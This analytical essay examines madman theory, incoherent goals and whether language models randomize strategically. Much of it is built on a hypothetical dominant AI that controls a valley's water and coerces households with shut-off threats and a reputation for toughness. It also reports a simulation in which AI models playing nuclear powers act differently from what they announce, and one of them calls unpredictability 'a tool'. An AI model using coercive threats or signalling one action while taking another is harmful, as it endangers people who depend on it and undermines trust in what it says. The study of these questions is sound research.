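The erratic great power is more dangerous to its neighbour than the selective one, whatever the neighbour does, yet it gets less from the neighbour. Frightening people more does not help if obeying doesn't reduce their fear. Random shut-offs in the valley failed for the same reason.

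Even a great power that spares those who concede can ask for too much, because the neighbour has to consider later demands. If the neighbour expects that giving up one town will bring demands for two more of the same value, conceding now means losing 60, and the selective great power's threat, which is worth 30, is no longer enough to make it concede. McManus and Andrew Kydd show something similar in a formal model. When a state expects to lose less from a war, its threats become more credible, but its target has more reason to fear that a concession will leave it weaker in the next dispute.

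McManus uses this reasoning to divide perceived madness into four types. A leader may seem to pursue extreme preferences rationally, or may seem not to weigh consequences at all. Either trait may be limited to certain issues or provocations (situational), or be part of the leader's character and show up everywhere (dispositional). The table gives her prediction and example leader for each type.

| | Extreme preferences | Doesn't weigh consequences |
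|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful: Muammar al-Qaddafi against Reagan |

Extreme preferences about a single issue work best because they make the leader's threats believable, while the opponent can still concede on that issue without expecting new demands soon after. A leader who flies into a rage when defied also gives opponents a reason to comply, but a weaker one, because the rage may not come and some opponents will risk defying him. Dispositional madness fails in both forms, because opponents expect a leader with extreme preferences about everything to keep making demands, and one with wild moods to attack even if nobody provokes him.

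In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia with a largely German population. British officials had been calling him mad for years. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, described him that month as "half mad", but after meeting him told the cabinet that he showed no signs of insanity. McManus argues that the British thought Hitler had extreme preferences about uniting Germans under one government, and believed or at least hoped that he was not extreme about anything else. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands, where few Germans lived. After that his promises had no credibility, though his threats were no less credible than before. Britain promised to defend Poland before the end of the month.

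Four cases chosen to illustrate a theory can't confirm it, and McManus claims only that they make it plausible. Britain also had other reasons to give way in 1938, including that it was not fully ready for war.

### What happened to leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the theory on a much larger set of cases. She used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed to others, then compared this with the record of militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. She examined 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders to see whether one started a dispute with the other, and 759 disputes to see whether the target responded with a threat or force of its own. The figures below come from her published correction, which fixed a miscoding of relative military power and changed her findings about powerful states.

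Leaders with a reputation for madness were more likely to be the targets of disputes. In an average observation, the chance that one leader would start a dispute with the other was 0.7 per cent. For a pair with that risk, McManus's estimates imply a chance of about 1.1 per cent if the potential target seems slightly mad and about 6 per cent if he seems very mad. Journalists may call a leader mad because his country is already on bad terms with theirs, but the effect of a strong reputation remained when McManus dropped quotations from the news reports, used only sources from outside the United States, or controlled for how closely each state sided with Washington.

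In a dispute that has already begun, the effect depends on who is stronger. The next table applies her estimates to the average dispute, in which the target responded 42 per cent of the time. It leaves out the direct effect of military power, which was small and not statistically significant.

| Share of the two sides' military power held by the state that starts the dispute | Leader has no reputation for madness | Leader seems slightly mad | Leader seems very mad |
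|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 42% | 15% | 38% |
| 90 per cent | 42% | 44% | 73% |

Weak states benefit most from having a leader who seems slightly mad. Their targets respond much less often, and this benefit is statistically significant as long as the state holds less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined power. A powerful state gains nothing from its leader's slight reputation for madness and does worse with a strong one. McManus explains this by the commitment problem. The more powerful a supposedly mad leader is, the less his targets can trust him to leave them alone after they give in, so they stand firm.

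McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017), in *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage*, counted how often news reports from 1986 to 2005 called leaders crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable or erratic. Targets responded to 43 per cent of the disputes that "really mad" leaders started, compared with 57 per cent for leaders who seemed sane. But the really mad leaders were about two-thirds less likely to end up winning anything. The finding about these leaders rests on little data, because they started only about 2 per cent of the 759 disputes, or around fifteen. The effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years instead of using recent ones, and an earlier version of the study had a result in the opposite direction.

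Power also has a different effect before a dispute begins. At that stage, seeming mad harmed weak leaders most, which the commitment problem doesn't explain. A very powerful leader who seemed only slightly mad attracted hardly any extra disputes. So the evidence that seeming mad hurts the strong comes from a small number of crises that were already under way.

Experiments provide more support for the theory. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments, randomly varying what respondents read and comparing their answers. He found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also significant disadvantages at home that could cancel them out. Because of the random assignment, these results can't be explained by leaders in trouble attracting bad press. But survey respondents aren't risking a war, so they may pay less attention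 to what the madman will want next.

McManus's 2025 talk *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which shares its main title with her earlier study, also drew on a survey and survey experiments. She reported that perceived madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong. This fits both the modest gains Schwartz found and the poor record of real leaders, since an experiment about a single threat would mainly measure the benefit.

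Psychologists have also found that displays of anger and emotional volatility can win concessions in negotiations. But a seller can usually make a deal with a moody buyer and never see him again, so the assurance problem is much smaller than between neighbouring states, or between a household and the only source of water in the valley. In the MIT Center for International Studies interview *Do madman tactics work?*, researcher Samuel Seitz lists reassurance, signalling and credibility as the problems that tend to make madman tactics fail.

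### What an already credible agent would gain

MIT Center for International Studies' *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* explains madman theory with a game of Chicken between a small car and a larger one. The small car's driver would come off worse in a crash, so he would normally swerve. If he is too drunk to weigh the risk, the other driver has to swerve instead, so recklessness gives the small car's driver leverage that the larger car's driver already had.

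The assurance calculation illustrates the same point. Take a weak state that nobody believes, with a 0.05 chance of attacking those who resist it and a 0.01 chance of attacking those who concede. If an attack does 100 units of damage to the target, the threat can extract a concession of at most 4. If a convincing act of madness raises the chances to 0.4 and 0.1, the state can extract up to 30. A dominant agent might start at 0.95 and 0.02, which already lets it extract up to 93. If the same act raised its chances to 0.99 and 0.2, that maximum would fall to 79. These figures are invented, but any agent that already punishes nearly everyone who resists can hardly make its threat more certain, and it has a lot of assurance to lose.

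Some of a dominant agent's threats may still be hard to believe. If the valley's water system wants a large harvest, it can't plausibly threaten to cut off all forty households, because it would lose the crop. An AI that still depends on human labour and a great power facing an equal have the same problem with many of their threats. Such an agent could use a reputation for toughness, and its size makes one easier to acquire. With forty encounters ahead and b at 0.5, the Kreps-Wilson threshold falls below one in a trillion. That number isn't realistic, since it assumes forty households that reason perfectly and know that the others do too. But an agent does gain more from making an example of someone when it has many encounters ahead. To build this reputation, the water system would have to shut off every household that defied it and leave the others alone, which would look to the households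 like a strict rule rather than caprice.

The evidence from human leaders applies only in part to a dominant agent. The leaders' targets had armies, and the disputes data record whether those armies responded. A household can't fight the water system, but it can hide water, lie about what it has planted, join with its neighbours or leave. Like fighting, these forms of resistance become more attractive when obedience offers no protection. Schwartz's domestic costs may not apply at all, because they fall on leaders who answer to a public, and a dominant agent may not answer to anyone.

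The weaker player acts on the chances it perceives, which may differ from the real ones. A system might shut off water only to households that cheat, but its shut-offs could still appear random if no household can follow how it identifies cheating. If households think their chance of losing water is 0.6 when they cheat and 0.5 when they don't, they will respond as they would to an erratic system. The system would then suffer the disadvantages of a reputation for irrationality without seeking one. It could avoid most of them by explaining what triggers a shut-off, even if it kept the rest of its plans secret.

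## How do incoherent goals produce erratic treatment?

If a water system had incoherent goals, no single aim would explain its shut-offs. Goals can be incoherent in at least four ways, and each would leave a different pattern in the households' log.

| Source of the incoherence | What the households would see |
|---|---|
| Preferences form a cycle | Treatment depends on which options are open to the system that day |
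| Context triggers different goals | The same request gets opposite answers when its wording or setting changes |
| Goals change over time | Months of consistent treatment, then a sudden break |
| Several drives have no settled weights | Close cases go either way, although nothing about the request has changed |

Suppose a request mentioning crops makes the system pursue the largest harvest, and one mentioning the reservoir makes it pursue conservation. A farmer who asks for two hours of water to save her beans gets three, while her neighbour, who asks for two hours "now that the reservoir is up", gets none. The households could find this trigger by sending the same request in different words. A coherent system also responds to context, but its aim stays the same. It might refuse water the day before a storm because watering then would serve that aim less well.

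A change over time is easy to miss in a log. If the system favours the harvest for two years and conservation for the next two, nearly all its refusals will fall in the second period, but a household that pools all four years may conclude that the system refuses about half of all requests at random.

Unsettled weights can make a system treat the same farm inconsistently. Suppose the system scores each policy by its effect on the harvest and the reservoir. Subsidizing a farm's water scores 10 for the harvest and 2 for the reservoir, while restricting it scores 3 and 8. If w is the weight on the harvest and 1 − w the weight on the reservoir, subsidizing wins when 10w + 2(1 − w) is greater than 3w + 8(1 − w), or when w is above 6/13 (about 0.46). A system with a fixed weight of 0.5 would subsidize this farm every time. If the weight varies uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 from one decision to the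 next, the farm gets the subsidy about 69 per cent of the time.

### Three drives and no favourite

An agent's preferences can cycle even when each of its drives ranks the options consistently. Suppose the agent has three drives and three ways to treat a farm: subsidize its water, ignore it or restrict it.

| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a large harvest | Subsidize | Ignore | Restrict |
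| B: low spending | Ignore | Restrict | Subsidize |
| C: control over the households | Restrict | Subsidize | Ignore |

The system compares two options at a time and chooses the one that most of its drives rank higher. Drives A and C rank subsidizing above ignoring, A and B rank ignoring above restricting, and B and C rank restricting above subsidizing. So the system prefers subsidizing to ignoring, ignoring to restricting, and restricting to subsidizing.

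The farm's treatment then depends on which two options are available. If a broken valve makes restriction impossible, the farm gets a subsidy. If the subsidy fund is empty, the system leaves the farm alone. If the farmer files a complaint that the system has to act on, the system restricts her water.

When all three options are available, the order of comparison determines the outcome. If the system first compares subsidizing with ignoring, subsidizing wins but then loses to restricting, so the farm is restricted. If it first compares ignoring with restricting, the farm ends up with a subsidy. The option left out of the first comparison always wins. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), list this vulnerability to whoever sets the agenda among the penalties of cyclic choice. If the order depends on something like how the system's files are sorted,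 the log may look like the results of a lottery with equal odds. But a household that worked out the rule could predict its treatment exactly, or arrange to get the subsidy.

Students of voting have known about such cycles since the eighteenth century and call them the Condorcet paradox. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority rule can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. For an agent with many drives, this means that knowing how it chooses between subsidizing and ignoring, and between ignoring and restricting, doesn't reveal how it will choose between subsidizing and restricting.

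May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by several criteria will sometimes have circular preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each candidate beat one rival on two of the three qualities and lost to the other on two. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, always preferring the candidate who was better on two of the three qualities. The other 45 had consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. The experiment was small and the choices were hypothetical, but it suggests that a cycle is less likely when one consideration outweighs the rest.

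A sensible rule of thumb can also create a cycle of preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an employer who picks the more experienced of two applicants if their IQ scores are within three points of each other, and the more intelligent one otherwise. The employer prefers an applicant with an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience to one with 117 and three years, and prefers that one to an applicant with 120 and no experience. But the employer also prefers the applicant with 120 to the one with 115, because their scores differ by five points.

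Even a benevolent agent can treat people erratically. If the water system wanted only to give the forty households what most of them would choose, its preferences could form a cycle, because one majority might prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

### Draining an agent with cyclic preferences

An agent with cyclic preferences seems easy to exploit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The professor would give up $500 to move up one rank, but would drop two ranks for an extra $1,000. A corrupt dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor is back on the original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

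The water system could avoid this simple scheme by thinking ahead. Suppose it currently subsidizes a farm, and a contractor offers to switch it to restricting the farm, then to ignoring the farm, then back to subsidizing it, for a small fee each time. The system can predict that it would accept the third switch, so accepting the second would return it to subsidizing the farm after paying three fees. It prefers restricting the farm after paying one fee, so it accepts the first switch and declines the second.

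Gustafsson's improved version puts the fee first. The contractor announces three offers in advance:

1. The system can pay a small fee to go on subsidizing and hear no more offers.
2. If it declines, it can switch to ignoring the farm for free.
3. If it declines that too, it can switch to restricting the farm for free.

The system reasons backwards from the third offer, where it would switch because it prefers restricting to subsidizing. At the second offer it would therefore choose ignoring, which it prefers to restricting. This leaves it choosing at the start between ignoring the farm and subsidizing it with a fee, so it pays the fee. It could have kept subsidizing without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the victim pays over $1,000,000, provided that the preferences stay cyclic when the price changes by a tiny amount at each step.

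He uses this to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and says he isn't assuming that such situations are likely. In the valley, the scheme needs someone who controls the order of the offers and can collect the fee. A dominant agent could refuse to meet the contractor or take the money back afterwards, so the households shouldn't expect the system's incoherent goals to bankrupt it.

### What makes an agent coherent

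The usual standard for a coherent agent comes from a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. By the theorem, an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they meet four conditions. In the table, an option can be a lottery over several outcomes.

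| Condition | What it requires | How the water system might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It has no settled ranking of a full reservoir against a full harvest |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Its three drives produce a cycle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't reverse a preference | It prefers subsidizing to ignoring, but switches if a storm has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the crop either way |
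| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is | It prefers a rich harvest to a modest one, but won't accept even the tiniest risk of a dry reservoir to get it |

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent that violates the independence or continuity axiom can still make decisions, but they can change in unintuitive ways as its probability estimates change. Such an agent might cut a farm's subsidy because the forecast chance of a storm changed slightly, even though the storm would do the same damage with or without the subsidy.

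Many writers on AI risk have argued that advanced systems will end up meeting all four conditions. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on Arbital, argues roughly that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. A sufficiently capable agent would notice this and stop. If that is right, incoherent goals are temporary, and the households could expect the system to become less erratic as it improved.

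### Must a capable agent become coherent?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, found that none of the theorems cited for this claim establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation or dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they apply to beliefs and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that may be false.

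Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be indifferent between them, in which case adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

The system with unsettled weights has a gap of this kind. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), theorists usually represent incomplete preferences with vectors or sets of utility functions rather than a single function. In the valley, each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives one function, and the system prefers a policy only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose the farmer fixes a leak, which raises her subsidy's reservoir score from 2 to 3. She now gets the subsidy about 92 per cent of the time, up from 69, but it isn't guaranteed until the score passes 3⅓, when subsidizing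 her ranks higher at every weight.

A gap also seems to make the system exploitable. The system might switch from subsidizing to restricting, then back to the same subsidy with a fee attached. It has no preference against either step, yet it ends up worse off than before. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Having turned down the free subsidy, the system would refuse the one with the fee and keep restricting.

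This doesn't go against the system's preferences, because it doesn't prefer the subsidy with the fee to restricting. Thornley proves that, under some assumptions, the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. The agent's strict preferences must be transitive, and it must know which offers are coming and be able to reason backwards from them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a formal rule by Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences in a similar way.

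An agent with this protection could still look capricious. Two farms might ask for the same subsidy on the same terms, and the system might refuse one because it had turned down a better version of that farm's deal months earlier. Comparing the two requests would not show the farmers why they were treated differently.

Gustafsson would object that what the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost, because only the options still available should affect whether a choice is rational. He uses this principle and several others to construct a more elaborate money pump that forces an agent with preferential gaps to pay. Thornley replies that the question is what capable AI systems will do, and that they have good reason to ignore a principle that leaves them open to exploitation. Thornley's position seems stronger as a prediction about behaviour, since following Gustafsson's principle would only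 lose the agent money.

Other philosophers also doubt that money pumps prove much about rationality. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) argues that they don't show that a constraint on preferences is inherently rational. Isaac Levi went further and rejected any argument that depends on a series of choices over time, a view the chapter disputes.

Thornley's policy works for an agent that hasn't settled how to weigh its drives, but it is much less help to one whose drives produce a cycle. In the contractor's scheme, it would stop the system from choosing restricting at the last offer, because the system would already have turned down ignoring, which it prefers to restricting. The system would go on subsidizing and pay nothing, but it would have to override its preference for restricting over subsidizing.

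One commenter called the essay's title plainly wrong, arguing that the cited results are real theorems about agents that behave coherently in some sense. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system without it. Another complaint was that hardly anyone believes every advanced AI must maximize expected utility exactly, since a single exception that never matters in practice would violate the conditions. Thornley answered that he was rejecting a weaker claim, namely that every agent that departs from expected utility would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

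The critics have a point about the title, and the request for a realistic example is a good one, but they offered no theorem that closes the gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that maximizing expected utility is computationally intractable, so an agent with limited resources may do better not to try. The theorems can't settle whether training or growing power removes incoherence in practice, which is an empirical question.

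### Complicated values and conflicting parts

An agent can have complicated values without being incoherent. The water system might care about the harvest, the reservoir, the fish downstream, fairness between families and the promises it made last year, and trade these off at fixed rates. Its decisions would then follow a hidden plan.

Conflicting parts of an agent are different, because one undoes what another has done. Suppose an agent controls the water for a field of beans, which needs five hours of water in spring and five in summer, and dies if it misses either. In spring the agent is driven by the harvest and grants the water. By summer it is driven by conservation and refuses the rest, so the beans die and the spring water is wasted.

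| Spring | Summer | Water used | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | 10 hours | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 hours | No |
| Grant | Refuse | 5 hours | No |

The last row is worse for the reservoir than refusing both times, and no better for the harvest. A system that cared about both might choose either of the other rows, depending on how it weighed the reservoir against the harvest, but no fixed weighting would favour the last one. If the households repeatedly find this kind of waste, that is better evidence that the system has conflicting parts than any number of surprising decisions. A single case is weaker evidence, because the system might have wrongly expected a wet summer.

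The test also depends on what the system could plausibly care about. Any log of decisions is consistent with an agent that wants only to make exactly those decisions on exactly those dates, and such an agent would be maximizing expected utility perfectly. The households can count the beans as wasted only if they can rule out both that kind of goal and less absurd hidden purposes, such as testing how the farmer would react.

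Unsettled weights can lead to waste when a project needs several decisions in a row to go the same way, as the beans do. If different drives determine separate cases, so that the system subsidizes one farm and restricts another, the farmers can't predict which of them will get the water, but neither decision undoes the other.

### Skilled at every separate act

A system with conflicting drives can shut off water as effectively as one with a single aim. In a week when conservation governs its decisions, it may find the hidden pipes, predict that families will fill their tanks the night before a shutoff, and close the valves a day early. The conflict between its goals becomes visible only when its actions are compared from one week to the next.

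For the households, one bad week can outweigh many good ones. Suppose conservation has a one-in-ten chance of governing the system each week, and when it does, the orchard gets no water. If one dry week kills a young orchard, its chance of surviving a year is 0.9 to the power of 52, or about 0.4 per cent. A steady system that gave the orchard nine-tenths of its water every week would use about the same amount over the year, and the trees might well live. The erratic system may replant the orchard expertly when the drive for the harvest returns, but the trees need years to bear fruit and will get an average of nine weeks before conservation takes over again.

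Conflicting drives make an agent worse at projects that need years of steady effort, including projects that would harm people. An agent that had to buy up the valley's wells one by one might keep selling them back. This protects people less as the agent becomes more dominant, because harming them then takes fewer steps. The water system already controls the valves, so it could cut off all forty households in an afternoon.

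## Do language models act unpredictably on purpose?

A language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores the possible tokens, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If a language model ran the valley's water system, the households might assume that its inspections were already random.

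A mixed strategy requires more than randomness. The player has to find probabilities that an opponent can't exploit, and then act with those probabilities. The water system has to inspect on just over a third of days, and randomness in its choice of words doesn't by itself make it inspect at that rate.

### Odds that a model can state but not follow

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o simple requests 200 times each. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 per cent of replies. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 about half the time. When they told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A all 200 times.

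GPT-4o could still describe the odds correctly. When the researchers asked it to write out the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. Across five tasks of this kind, its single answers misplaced an average of 52 per cent of the probability, compared with 3 per cent for its descriptions.

Changing the temperature, a setting that lets users adjust the randomness, doesn't solve the problem. If the scores of the two leading answers differ by d, at temperature T the higher-scoring one is e^(d/T) times as likely as the other. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more on some tasks. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the favoured answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the other. At 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split between them would need a temperature near 17.

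The problem grows during the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured it in OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The misplaced probability averaged 24 per cent before assistant training and rose at each of the three stages of that training, reaching 44 per cent.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found much the same in eight models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for "1" with probability 49 per cent and "0" otherwise, the models answered "0" almost every time. Yang and Zhang also set a practical task from genetics, in which a fragment of genetic code fits two genes equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, so to keep the totals in proportion, a model should assign the new fragment to A 40 per cent of the time. All five models tested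 on this task worked out the 40 per cent and then almost always answered B.

If the valley's operators told a model like this to inspect with probability 0.35, it would pick the more likely option every day and never inspect. Once the households noticed, they would cheat every day, and the system would lose 3 a day instead of the 0.35 its operators expected. If the operators raised the probability to 0.51, the model would inspect every day.

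### Handing the model a random number

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) tested six newer models, examining their choice of odds separately from their ability to follow them. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial.

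In one of Foster's tasks, which had no opponent and no prizes, he gave each model two letters and told it to choose one of them with a given probability. He used nine probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Whenever the two letters' probabilities differed, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna chose the less likely one only 6 times in 960. A model that always picks the likelier letter will miss the nine targets by at least 15.4 percentage points on average. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points.

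Thinking longer didn't help. Qwen's average error was 9.1 points when it had to answer at once and 18.4 when it reasoned first.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter with probability 0.25, a model can call the tool and choose that letter if the number is below 0.25. The models used the tool in almost every decision, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Because the samples were finite, even perfect randomizing would have produced an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others. With the tool, all six models therefore followed the prescribed odds about as closely as the experiment could measure.

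### Computing the mix, then picking one side of it

In Foster's other task, the models had to find the odds themselves. They played asymmetric matching pennies, in which the row player wants to match the column player and the column player wants to avoid a match. One version had these prizes in dollars, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | 800, 100 | 100, 200 |
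| **Row plays Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left one time in eight. If the $800 prize falls to $200, the row player still chooses Top half the time, but the column player now chooses Left half the time, because each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, as in the river game.

The models responded to their own prize instead. When that prize was largest, models in the row role chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 per cent chose Top in the equivalent game. A column player who knows the row player will choose Top will always play Right, so the row player gets $100 every time, compared with an average of $187.50 in equilibrium.

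Many models worked out the right answer. Foster read a random sample of replies, and in all 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the model computed the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. He sampled Haiku only as the column player. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

That reply is more reasonable than it looks. Foster's prompt described a one-time decision against a stranger, and as Gibbard pointed out, any single action in the mix does as well as the mix itself against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But other copies of Gemma reason the same way and choose the same action, so an opponent who has met one copy can predict the next. A water system dealing with forty households is predictable for the same reason, because the households can compare their logs.

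### Patterns that look like chance

When all the row player's prizes for matching were equal, all six models chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 96 per cent of replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so the row player chose Top close to half the time, as the equilibrium requires. From the totals alone, the models would have appeared to be choosing at random.

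Models imitated chance differently when they could see their earlier choices. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under this condition. At even odds, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 per cent of the time, but they did so by switching letters on 80 to 99 per cent of decisions. A fair coin would switch on about half. When the prompt asked for a letter with probability one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 runs. Random choice would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48.

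Households could exploit a fixed inspection quota. If the water system always makes three inspections in ten days, a household that has counted three by the end of the seventh day can take all the water it likes for the remaining three days.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open-weight models play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, where both players should choose each action half the time. When the models answered without reasoning first, the three larger ones matched those frequencies by alternating, and the smallest drifted towards one action. In some runs with token randomness switched off, one player won every round even though both players chose each action exactly half the time. The prompt told the models that the equilibrium was an even mix, so the even totals may only reflect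 that hint.

Wording can make a model's choices look erratic too. In the same study, the three larger models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models cooperated in every round when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, but no longer did so when the labels were neutral. To someone who didn't know about the labels, the models would seem to play the same game differently for no reason.

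Yang and Zhang changed the story around a game instead of the labels. In their version, a start-up chooses between a luxury and an affordable product, and a bigger rival tries to ruin it by guessing and matching its choice. The start-up earns $10 million from the luxury product or $15 million from the affordable one if the rival doesn't match it, and nothing if the rival does. Choosing luxury 60 per cent of the time guarantees an average of $6 million. The models they tested were much less likely to look for a mix here than in matching pennies. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury because it reasoned that the rival would expect the affordable product and block it. A rival that reasoned one step further would block luxury instead, and the start-up would earn nothing.

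### Declining to use the dice

In Foster's game, models with the random-number tool did not always use it. The third column in the table below covers the games in which the two players have different equilibrium odds.

| Model | Average error in following prescribed odds, without and with the tool (percentage points) | How often it drew a number in the game | Could an opponent profit when the model had the tool? |
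|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | Nearly always | Not detectably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 85% | Not detectably |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 94% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4, 1.4 | 62% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 38% at the largest prize | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6, 0.9 | 7% | Yes |

Gemma, Gemini and Qwen drew a random number in at least 96 per cent of decisions when their prizes were equal. As the prize for Top grew, they more often chose without drawing one, though a bigger prize gives an opponent more reason to expect Top. Nemotron kept drawing numbers, but its choices as the column player stayed far from equilibrium, so it presumably used the wrong odds.

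To test whether an opponent could profit, Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best action, then scored that action against the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than it would in equilibrium. No real opponent took part, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an opponent would notice the pattern. Haiku and Flash are the smaller, cheaper models in their makers' ranges, and larger ones might do better.

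Lingyu Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, focused on whether models choose to randomize at all. Two models each had seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and raced them against each other over seven rounds, using each horse once. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, because no plan can do better than break even against it. In every round, the software drew a random horse for each model, which could use that horse or pick one itself.

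The three stronger models, which included OpenAI's o4-mini, followed these suggestions much more when the prompt described random play as the equilibrium. The two weaker models kept to fixed habits regardless of the prompt, and one of them always sent out its fastest horse early. When a stronger model played a weaker one, it stopped randomizing and exploited those habits.

This experiment is the closest of these to a dominant agent facing weaker players, and its result fits the earlier argument that an agent has little reason to randomize against someone who can't exploit a pattern. But the study is small, with ten tournaments for each pair of models, and newer models have since replaced all the ones it tested.

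### Twenty-one nuclear crises

An agent can also act unpredictably to frighten its opponents, and a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London comes closer to testing that. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

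On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. This let Payne measure the signal-action gap, the difference between what a model announced and what it did. He gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models didn't see, and counted an action as matching the announcement if their numbers were within 50 points.

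| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the announcement | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Rivals rated its recent signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Wins in 12 games against other models | 8 | 6 | 4 |

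Gemini's written reasoning sounded like madman tactics. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman" but leaves open whether its erratic play was strategy or temperament.

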